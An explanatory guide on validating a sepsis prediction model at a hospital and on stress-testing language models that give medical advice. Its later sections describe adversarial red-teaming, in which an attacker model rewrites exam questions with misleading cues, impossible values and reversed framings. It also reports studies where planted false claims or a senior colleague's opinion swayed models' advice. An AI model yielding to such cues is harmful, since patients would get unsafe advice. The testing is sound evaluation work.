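The statement should specify the patients, the condition to detect, when staff will see the score and what they will do in response. Even the definition of the condition can change the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions of sepsis to 198,494 patient encounters at nine hospitals in and near Massachusetts. Depending on the definition, the number of encounters classified as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC of the same scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

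The planned response to an alert determines whether testers should count patients or predictions. The Epic model calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, so testers can do either. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for 31,951 Boston-area hospitalizations in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. For the patient-level figure, they took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. For the prediction-level figure, they checked each hour whether the latest scores correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. This gave an average AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

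The patient-level method ignores false alarms that a septic patient set off days earlier. Short stays also improve its results, since patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours and had little time to trigger an alert. The method may still suit a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch. If every alert calls a nurse to the bedside, the prediction-level figure is closer to what the nurse will experience.

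The hospital should also decide before the test which results would count as failure, such as a sensitivity below 60% or more alerts than the nurses can answer. Otherwise, with so many measures available, the hospital could easily find one afterwards that makes the model look good.

### External validation on past cases

For external validation, the hospital runs the model unchanged on its own recent records and compares the scores with patients' outcomes. The hospital must choose a period that reflects current practice. It must also decide which scores to count, because a score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may look like a correct prediction but comes too late to help.

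The precision of the results depends mainly on the number of positive cases. Dutta and colleagues used a method that Riley and colleagues published in 2021 to calculate the minimum sample needed to estimate each performance measure to a chosen precision. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 positive cases. If 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 50% to 70%. Narrowing it to five percentage points on either side requires about 370 septic patients, or more than 12,000 admissions at a hospital where 3% of patients develop sepsis.

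Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the results as an AUROC of 0.63 and, at an alert threshold of 6, a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Since 6.6% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, these figures imply that the model raised alerts in about 6,900 hospitalizations, of which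 about 840 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,700 cases.

The two evaluations defined sepsis differently, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures doesn't cleanly measure how badly the model transferred to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

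Other evaluations suggest that these choices greatly affect the results. Dutta and colleagues cite one study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. In another they cite, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy may have come from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

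Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses. That is true, but a higher threshold cannot catch more cases, and the model already missed two thirds of them at a threshold of 6.

The definition of sepsis does not fully explain the Epic sepsis model's results either. Patel and colleagues list nine other hospitals, all from one study, where the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that performance was worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Pooling the published tests gives an AUROC of 0.65. Developers' figures are sometimes closer to those from published tests. For Epic's index of general deterioration, Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 from Epic's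 own sites.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. The table shows each system's results at the threshold that gave it 60% sensitivity.

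| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second did better at every site. The comparison leaves out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because the developer advises against using scores from that period. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

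Results also vary outside sepsis. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests, but specificity fell by up to 24%. One chest X-ray model's sensitivity for edema fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at a second hospital.

### A silent trial on current cases

Old records may contain corrections and test results that arrived after the model would have had to produce its score. In a silent trial, the model instead runs on live data, but staff do not see the output. The hospital can find out whether inputs arrive in time, how many alerts there would be on a busy day, and how much earlier the model flags a problem than doctors do.

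Hiding the model's output from staff also keeps it from influencing the outcome data. In the study of four health systems, staff received the alerts, and the criteria for sepsis included staff having ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that later made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced. They could not run both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

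From March to August 2024, Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of the second version, which they had trained on about 250,000 of their own earlier encounters. The system stored its scores in the patient record without showing them to clinicians, and the researchers checked 35 records by hand to confirm that their automated definitions of sepsis worked. At a threshold of 9, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82.4% of septic patients, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. It flagged 21.2% of all encounters, and 11.4% of those flagged involved sepsis.

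Counting only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC. But counting only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors may therefore have already suspected sepsis during some of the 3.4 hours of warning.

The trial has to run until it includes enough positive cases. A hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month, 3% of whom develop sepsis, needs a little over three months to reach 100 cases and about a year to reach 370. Some failures show up much sooner, such as many missing scores or most alerts arriving after treatment has started, and the hospital can then stop the trial and fix the problem before collecting more data. A silent trial cannot show whether patients would benefit, because nobody acts on the alerts.

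### Choosing a threshold and recalibrating

A hospital should not use another site's threshold. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Emory's threshold would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan. Tuttle and colleagues used 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and got a sensitivity of 62%.

A hospital can choose a threshold by deciding how many false alarms staff would accept to catch one more case. Per 1,000 encounters in Dutta and colleagues' trial, about 29 patients had sepsis. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 24 of them, along with 187 patients without sepsis. If one caught case is worth 20 false alarms, the alerts have a net benefit of 24 − 187/20, or about 15 cases per 1,000 encounters. If it is worth only five, the net benefit is 24 − 187/5, or about −13, so the hospital would do better with no alerts than with this threshold.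 The break-even point is just under eight false alarms per case. Decision curve analysis repeats this calculation over a range of values, and Dutta and colleagues found a benefit only when they gave false alarms little weight.

Silencing repeated alerts to reduce the burden needs its own test. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms often silenced later, useful alerts.

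A threshold is enough if staff see only an alert, but if they see a percentage, the hospital must also check calibration. The second version of the Epic model produces scores from 0 to 100 that look like percentages, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In Dutta and colleagues' trial, the positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

When a model does state probabilities, a common way to recalibrate it is to fit two numbers, a and b, on local cases:

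new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing a corrects for a difference in prevalence, and changing b corrects risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, a stated risk of 80% becomes 67%, and one of 20% becomes 33%. Estimating two numbers takes far fewer cases than fitting a whole new model, but the hospital should still check the recalibrated risks, and any new threshold, on cases it did not use to set them.

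If b is positive, recalibration does not change how patients are ranked, so it cannot improve AUROC. A value of b near zero is a sign of failure because the scores have almost no relationship with local outcomes.

### Subgroups that an average hides

Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients belong to one group. A model that is right for 92% of that group and 60% of the other patients has an average accuracy of 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 60%, or 88.8%. A second model that is right for 88% of the large group and 80% of the small one averages 87.2%. If the hospital compares only the averages, it will choose the first model, which makes twice as many errors in the small group.

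In the sepsis data, Tuttle and colleagues applied the same threshold of 25 to every patient. Among those over 69, the model caught 67% of septic patients but raised false alarms for almost a third of those without sepsis. Among those under 34, it raised very few false alarms but caught only 35% of septic patients. AUROC doesn't reveal how many septic patients the model missed in the younger group, since it was higher for that group (0.87) than for the older one (0.75). Only 54 patients under 34 had sepsis, so the confidence interval for that 35% runs from about 22% to 48%.

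Each subgroup needs enough positive cases for testing, and even very large studies can have too few. Among the 1,397 obstetric admissions in Dutta and colleagues' trial, AUROC was 0.80 under one definition of sepsis and 0.04 under another, but each figure was based on a single positive case. If a group is too small to test, the hospital can collect more cases, pool data with similar hospitals or exclude the group from the model's intended use.

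A large group of easy cases can also make a model look better than it is for the patients for whom its predictions matter most. In the same trial, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Differences between hospitals in the earlier table may partly reflect how many easy cases each hospital had.

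The hospital can also group patients by how similar they are to the model's training data. In *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) found that intensive care and fall-risk predictions were worse for patients unlike those in the training data, and proposed identifying such patients as part of external validation.

### Accuracy on the line

When researchers train many models and plot each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from elsewhere, the points often lie close to a rising line. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, suggests that the best model at the developer's hospital will also be the best at a new one. Some researchers have taken it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

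*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data often results from averaging over very different cases. The researchers' method, OODSelect, looks for a part of the new data where the relationship is reversed. They train hundreds or thousands of models and record which ones classify each new case correctly. OODSelect gives every case a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights step by step so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on the selected cases. A penalty keeps the selection close to a chosen size. The researchers then check the result on models that were not used in the selection.

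The researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed an abnormal finding, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all the new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy on new ones was 0.86. Using OODSelect, they found 55,000 of the new images, 77% of the total, for which the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients whose X-rays showed an enlarged central chest area. In the other datasets, the largest selections with a clear negative correlation ranged from 6% of the new data, for drawings of objects, to about half, for online comments.

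The selections are not just hard cases. When Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, and random selections stayed on the line. The reversal was weaker but still present when they selected images with one family of network and tested with another.

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. A negative correlation describes the order of the models, not how far apart they are, so this doesn't mean that the model fails for three quarters of patients. Suppose one model is right for 70% of the selected images and 90% of the rest, while another is right for 72% and 60%. If the selected images make up 77% of the total, the first model averages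 75% and the second 69%. The first is worse on the selected images, but only by two points.

A hospital cannot easily use OODSelect, because the method requires many models and correct answers for the new cases. It also selects images without describing them in a way that would let a radiologist recognise similar patients. The study is still a good reason to compare products on local patients with particular conditions, rather than choose between them on average accuracy alone.

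### Whether fairness corrections survive a change of hospital

Some developers correct a model during training so that its error rates are similar for different groups of patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benefit carries over to other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, some with corrections that gave more weight to poorly served groups or removed information about age, sex or race from the network's internal features. They measured fairness mainly as the difference between groups in the share of ill patients the model missed.

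The corrections worked on new images from Boston. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those 80 or over. Some corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

Models with higher AUROC at their original site generally had higher AUROC on X-rays from other sites, but fairness at the original site often did not predict fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five, models with smaller gaps between patient groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston only weakly predicted smaller gaps elsewhere. In a separate test, a model trained on Californian X-rays wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate in California. In Boston, the rate was 0.8 percentage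 points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between them.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital was therefore a poor strategy. Gaps at other sites were smaller, on average, when Yang and colleagues chose the model whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group. Developers can use this finding, but a buyer still has to measure each group's error rates locally. The buyer should also check calibration by group, because the models with the most equal error rates for clearing healthy patients tended to have larger calibration differences between groups.

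### Retraining locally or using one model everywhere

Local retraining can adapt a model to a hospital's patients, equipment and ways of recording data. The second Epic version did better than the first after local retraining, but Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed problems with its inputs and its definition of sepsis, so it is unclear whether the retraining caused the improvement. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the second version would have performed without it.

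Tuttle and colleagues tested that version at different hospitals. Its patient-level AUROC of 0.86 was within the range of the adjusted models, so the adjustment may add little. Its prediction-level figure of 0.62 was much lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found for their locally trained model with the same eight-hour horizon, but the two teams calculated and averaged the figures differently. To find out whether the adjustment helps, a hospital would have to run both versions silently on the same patients.

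Retraining has drawbacks that a comparison of AUROCs doesn't show. Each local version needs its own tests because of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Small hospitals may also have too few cases to retrain a model. The two small rural hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' trial had a total of 102 septic patients in five and a half months, which is enough for a rough test but far too few to train a complex model.

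Most sites do better to start with a shared model trained on data from many hospitals, then recalibrate it and set its threshold locally. The radiology review also found that models trained on data from several centres performed better at other sites. Retraining makes sense when the shared model ranks local patients poorly and the hospital has thousands of positive cases and staff who can repeat the tests after every update.

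### Adopting, adapting or refusing the model

A hospital can adopt a model unchanged if it meets the limits set at the start, including those for each important subgroup. If the model ranks patients well but raises too many alerts or gives inaccurate risk estimates, a new threshold or recalibration may be enough. The hospital should refuse the model if it ranks patients poorly, if its useful alerts come after doctors have already acted, or if it performs poorly for a subgroup that cannot safely be left out. By these standards, the first version of the Epic model should have failed at Michigan, because changing the threshold could not make up for an AUROC of 0.63.

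The second version is a candidate for adaptation. Dutta and colleagues found that its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so a hospital could use it in the emergency department alone. The hospital could also change how staff respond to an alert. At the four health systems, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who became septic within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who became septic at any time during the stay. Wong and colleagues suggest that the longer horizon could suit a watch list.

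Refusing a new model can also leave a site with a worse one. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. These organisations can compare the two versions on their own patients by running the new one silently while the old one continues to raise alerts.

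## Testing language models that give medical advice

A sepsis model takes a fixed set of readings and returns a score, so a hospital can use old records to count how often it was right or wrong. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, take any text, and often images, and answer in prose. Doctors ask them about diagnoses and treatments, and patients ask them whether a symptom needs urgent care. People can describe the same patient in many ways, and a model that answers one description well may answer another badly.

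### Why testers alter the questions

The developer of a sepsis model can list the hospitals and years its training data came from, so a buyer can check whether local patients resemble the patients in that data. Nobody outside the company that built a large language model can make the same check, because the training text is vast and unpublished. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the base models and training methods of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products built for clinicians, are not public either.

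Even a full list of the training documents would not settle whether a patient's message is out-of-distribution (OOD). The list may include a journal article about someone with the same rare disease, written in specialist terms that no patient would use. It is hard to say whether the patient's own description would then count as OOD. A drug approved last month is one of the few topics a tester can be sure the training text did not cover, but a model with web search can look it up.

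A model's training data may also include the test questions. MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, has been public for years. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Benchmarks* that developers can raise their models' scores on such sets by training on the questions, deliberately or not.

Testers start with a question the model can answer and change one thing about it. Suppose a model correctly tells a man with crushing chest pain to go to the emergency department. Adding that he had his appendix out in 1998 should not change the advice, but replacing the chest pain with a sore wrist should. Tests need both kinds of change, because a model that sent everyone to the emergency department would pass any test made only of irrelevant additions.

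### Taking away the image, the options or both

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published stress tests of models that read images as well as text, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5. Topol (2026), one of the researchers, said when announcing the results that the models are not ready. The figures here come from the version the team circulated in 2025.

The simplest test removed the image from questions based on two medical journals, JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87% to 83% on the JAMA questions and from 81% to 68% on the NEJM ones. Those scores do not show that the model was cheating, since a doctor could also answer many of the questions from the patient's history. The team therefore selected NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give an accuracy of 20%.

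| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, all wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 37% | 17% |
| o3 | 62% | 38% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 59% | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 3% | 2% |

Four of the five models did much better than chance on questions about images, even without the images. Their advantage disappeared when the team replaced the four wrong options with other plausible ones, so the original options must have contained clues to the answer. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually declined to answer. Declining is the right response to a missing scan in a clinic, but it would put the model last in a ranking by accuracy.

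Shuffling the options had a smaller effect. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 38% to 32%, and with the image it rose slightly.

In the last image test, the team changed the correct answer by replacing each picture with one that supported a different option, and left the text alone. GPT-5 fell from 83% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 81% to 48% and o4-mini from 72% to 38%. The researchers take these drops as a sign that the models relied on learned associations between images and answers and did not reliably interpret the pictures. That may be so, but the text still described the original patient. A radiologist whose film contradicted the history would ask whether it belonged to someone else, but the multiple-choice format gave the models no way to report a mismatch.

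### Attacks that adapt to the model

Pan and colleagues built a system that uses one language model to try to make another fail. They call this dynamic red-teaming. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *Nature Health* published the work in July 2026 as *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, with the same main results as the August 2025 preprint.

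Each model was tested on a sample of 100 MedQA questions that it had answered correctly. The attacker had six tools for altering a question: replace the right answer with "none of the options are correct", ask which treatment is not the best, double the number of wrong options, add irrelevant sentences, add a misleading cue such as a senior doctor's opinion, or change a vital sign or test result to an impossible value. It read the model's reply and, if the answer was still right, chose another tool, for up to five rounds.

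The median model gave a wrong answer to 94% of the questions it had first got right. The most robust, o4-mini, failed on 69%. The researchers also tested six of the best models on HealthBench, a set of open-ended cases that physicians wrote, each with a marking scheme. Here the attacker used only the last three tools, and the models failed 76% of the time on average.

These percentages show how often a determined attacker can find an error, which is very different from how often a doctor would meet one. Reversing a question to ask for the wrong treatment fooled the models 60% of the time on its own, and three independent attempts with that success rate would fool a model on about 94% of questions. Keeping only the questions a model got right the first time also makes the model look more fragile, because some of those answers were lucky and any change can only lower the score. A model with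 an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would "fail" 20% of such a test even if the questions stayed the same.

Pan and colleagues rate their attacks by plausibility, with a mistyped value or a misinformed patient as highly plausible and the reversed question, a logic puzzle, as implausible in a clinic. They argue that failing the reversed question still shows that the model had memorised an association without understanding the medicine. But the models may have misread it because they had been trained on thousands of questions in the usual form, which would matter less to a hospital that never asks reversed questions. The impossible values are harder to dismiss because those attacks also succeeded on open-ended cases, and records do contain typing errors.

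The study's fabrication figures should also be read with caution. Pan and colleagues report that widely used models made factual errors in more than 74% of answers. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an account by the Munich machine-learning centre where several of them work, stresses that the models made these errors without adversarial prompting. But the prompts had already caused GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to fabricate every time, so the result is weak evidence of how often models err on ordinary questions. The automatic fact-checker was also right only 82% of the time.

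### False statements in the question

Someone who asks for medical advice may state something untrue, and a safe model should notice. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 study, tested this with illogical requests. Its materials included 550 common drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. Because both names refer to the same drug, it would be illogical, for instance, to warn patients off the brand and recommend the generic as a safer alternative. The study found that models did not reliably resist illogical requests even when they knew enough to spot the flaw, so a quiz on drug names would have missed the problem.

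The false statement can also appear in a hospital's own documents. In a Mount Sinai study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, researchers put false claims into discharge notes, the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves. This is a realistic test for any model that summarises records. The model has to rely on most of what a note contains, and the next doctor may never see the original.

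Opinions can mislead a model as effectively as false facts. In another part of the red-teaming study, Pan and colleagues added one sentence to a case, appealing, for example, to authority or to a recent memorable patient. This changed the models' recommendations in 81% of cases. Rewriting the patient's words in another dialect or language, or to express anger or anxiety, changed the recommendations in about 24%.

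### The right answer for a different place

Marinka Zitnik, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, and her colleagues use the term "contextual errors" for answers that are medically reasonable in general but wrong for the setting in which someone asked. A model might suggest influenza for a fever with aching joints, which is sensible in Oslo in January but could be dangerous in a city with a dengue outbreak. It might recommend a scan that a rural clinic cannot perform, or consider only the heart when a cardiologist asks about a patient whose main problem is neurological.

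These errors resemble concept shift, because the best answer to the same question depends on information missing from the text. If the patient's location is missing, more medical knowledge cannot help. The model has to request the location, or the hospital has to supply it. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, quotes a similar observation from the Arise report, that frontier models do very well on complex reasoning but "break down when uncertainty, missing information, or changing context is introduced".

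To test for contextual errors, a tester keeps the patient's story and changes only the country, the clinic or the specialty of the person asking. Local doctors must write down beforehand which changes should affect the advice, so that the test doesn't penalise a model for adjusting its advice appropriately. In their fairness tests, Pan and colleagues changed the patient's ethnicity, income or housing. The recommendation shifted in 24% of cases, and they counted these shifts as bias. A patient's ethnicity should rarely affect how urgently they need care, but a doctor might well change a discharge plan on learning that a patient who needs refrigerated insulin has no home.

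### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that lets members of the public link their medical records and ask about their health. Less than seven weeks later, *Nature Medicine* published a test of the chatbot by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the test as the tool's first independent safety evaluation.

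To test ChatGPT Health, researchers wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 specialties, and three physicians used published guidelines to agree how urgent each was. According to TechBriefly (2026), the researchers then ran each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as race, gender and barriers to care, which produced 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Medical Economics notes that ChatGPT Health sometimes mentioned the warning signs in its explanation but still advised waiting.

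epocrates reports that the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the message played down the symptoms. If 10% of answers would otherwise have been less urgent, that increase would raise the share to about 57%. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

The 52% represents 33 of 64 answers about only four scenarios, according to an analysis of the released data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). Two scenarios describe worsening asthma and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of one of the four in their basic versions, without the added pressures.

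Fraile Navarro and colleagues also questioned the format. The original prompt required the model to answer with a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Patients don't write like that, so the team ran the 60 basic scenarios through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording and the form of the answer, but they did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

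| Question | Answer | Correct, all 60 scenarios | Not urgent enough, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Patient-style wording made little difference to the error rate on emergencies when the model answered with a letter. The error rate rose to 50% when the model wrote freely and two other language models converted its prose into a letter. In all of these errors, the model had recommended care the same day, but those two models recorded its answer as C (care within 24 to 48 hours). Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present, and in a real conversation the patient could have said whether it was.

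The scoring doesn't explain everything. A person whose asthma is getting worse may need the emergency department now, and "today" could be too late. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the models' recommendations from the judges' scoring. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

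Their paper concludes that the 52% figure did not reproduce consistently across models. However, one smaller result partly supports the original study. The team used the original prompt to run all 16 versions of the two emergencies that described only symptoms. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 answers, but Claude Opus did so in only 16 and was particularly inconsistent when the message played down the symptoms. The same remark could therefore still affect the advice from Claude Opus, which was released after ChatGPT Health, though it did not affect the advice from GPT-5.2.

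### High scores, real care and superseded models

General-purpose language models score well on standard medical tests. TechTarget describes a 2026 comparison of three such models with two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, GPT-5.2 94.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 90.2%, while both clinical products scored just under 90%. On 500 HealthBench items, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and the clinical products just over 60. Twelve clinicians also preferred the general-purpose models' answers to 100 real questions from physicians, without knowing which system had written each answer.

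Language models have also done well in simulated consultations. A fine-tuned Google model and 20 primary-care physicians each held text conversations with actors playing patients, in 159 scenarios. The model's leading diagnosis was right in 78% of cases and the physicians' in 66%, though the physicians were not used to working by text chat.

There is less evidence from live care. Tangermann, in *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*, quotes *Nature Medicine*'s view that evidence of value to patients, clinicians or health systems "remains scarce". *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on clinical benchmarks, points out that many health AI systems with strong results on past data failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores helped patients. It recommends using benchmarks to choose candidates and never to justify deployment. Stress tests should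 be interpreted with the same caution, since a model that fails an artificial test might still be useful to a doctor who checks its advice.

Defenders of the models also object that stress tests describe products people no longer use. Pan and colleagues' results, published in a journal eleven months after the preprint, cover models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. By March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues were testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The objection is fair as far as the percentages go, and nobody should quote the 94% as a property of current models.

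Higher exam scores do not show that these weaknesses are gone. In Pan and colleagues' study, o4-mini scored over 90% on MedQA even after they changed the instructions, but the attacker still defeated it on 69% of the questions it had answered correctly. A newer model scored 97% on the same exam, but it may or may not withstand the same attack. The only way to find out is to repeat the stress test on that model, which a hospital can do without waiting for a published study.

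### A test list for each model update

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) uses 40 pairs of cases for each kind of stress. Each pair presents the same clinical content in a plain version and an altered version. The alterations include padding the case with 30% to 50% irrelevant material, replacing medical terms with everyday ones, and telling events out of order. A hospital could copy this design using its own cases, with identifying details removed, and combine it with the tests above.

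| Change to the case | Answer that passes |
|---|---|
| None; ask again in a new session | Same advice |
| Remove the image, or a fact the decision depends on | Names what is missing and asks for it |
| Attach another patient's image | Points out the mismatch |
| Add irrelevant history, everyday wording, fear or a jumbled order of events | Same advice |
| Insert a false claim, an impossible value or a senior colleague's wrong opinion | Challenges it |
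| Add a remark that plays down the symptoms | Same urgency |
| Change the country, clinic or specialty | Changes only where local doctors said it should |
| Ask for a letter, a short note or free text | Same advice |

The first row is the control. If the model changes its advice in 5 of 100 unchanged cases and in 12 of 100 cases with irrelevant history added, the added history accounts for only about seven of the 12 changes. The hospital should score every case, including those the model originally got wrong, and use the same instructions and answer format that staff will use.

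Measuring the similarity between two answers is a poor way to score them, because they can be almost identical in wording but differ in a dose or in the word "not". *CLINIC* (2025), a set of multilingual tests, uses this method for some of its perturbations. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) has a language model score the answers first. People then check every high-risk item, every disagreement and a fixed share of the routine ones, which takes less time than checking every answer.

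Forty pairs are enough to find a common failure but not to rule out a rare one. If a model passes all 40, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, and it would take 300 passes in a row to lower that limit to 1%. A hospital with limited time should put most of its cases into the rows where an error would do the most harm, such as emergencies with played-down symptoms.

Testers should run the old and new versions of a model on the same cases on the same day. A new version that scores higher overall may still accept a tenfold overdose that the old one flagged. The hospital should then hold back the update until someone has fixed the error or blocked the use in which it occurs. Testers should keep the cases private and include some new ones each time, because a published case can end up in the next model's training data.

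## Recognising inputs the model was not built for

Tests before deployment cover only the kinds of case that testers thought of. Once a system is in use, a hospital can add an input gate, which checks each new case before the model's answer reaches anyone. Cases that pass go to the model, while those that fail go back to staff for correction or to someone who decides them without the model.

### Simple checks

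The simplest gates check that an input falls within the model's intended use. For a sepsis model trained on adults, a gate can reject patients under 18, patients with no blood count and, as in the creatinine example, patients with a laboratory value outside the training range. Image software can read the type of scan from the file's label and reject pictures that are too dark or blurred to interpret. Staff can easily understand these rejections and can often fix the problem by taking another photograph or entering the right unit.

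Because file labels can be wrong, some gates examine the image itself. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, tested this on 61,143 images, separating colour photographs of the retina from everything else, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and other kinds of retinal imaging. A simple classifier used 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the visible area is and whether all four corners are dark. Its AUROC was 1.000, the same as a neural network's, and it took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

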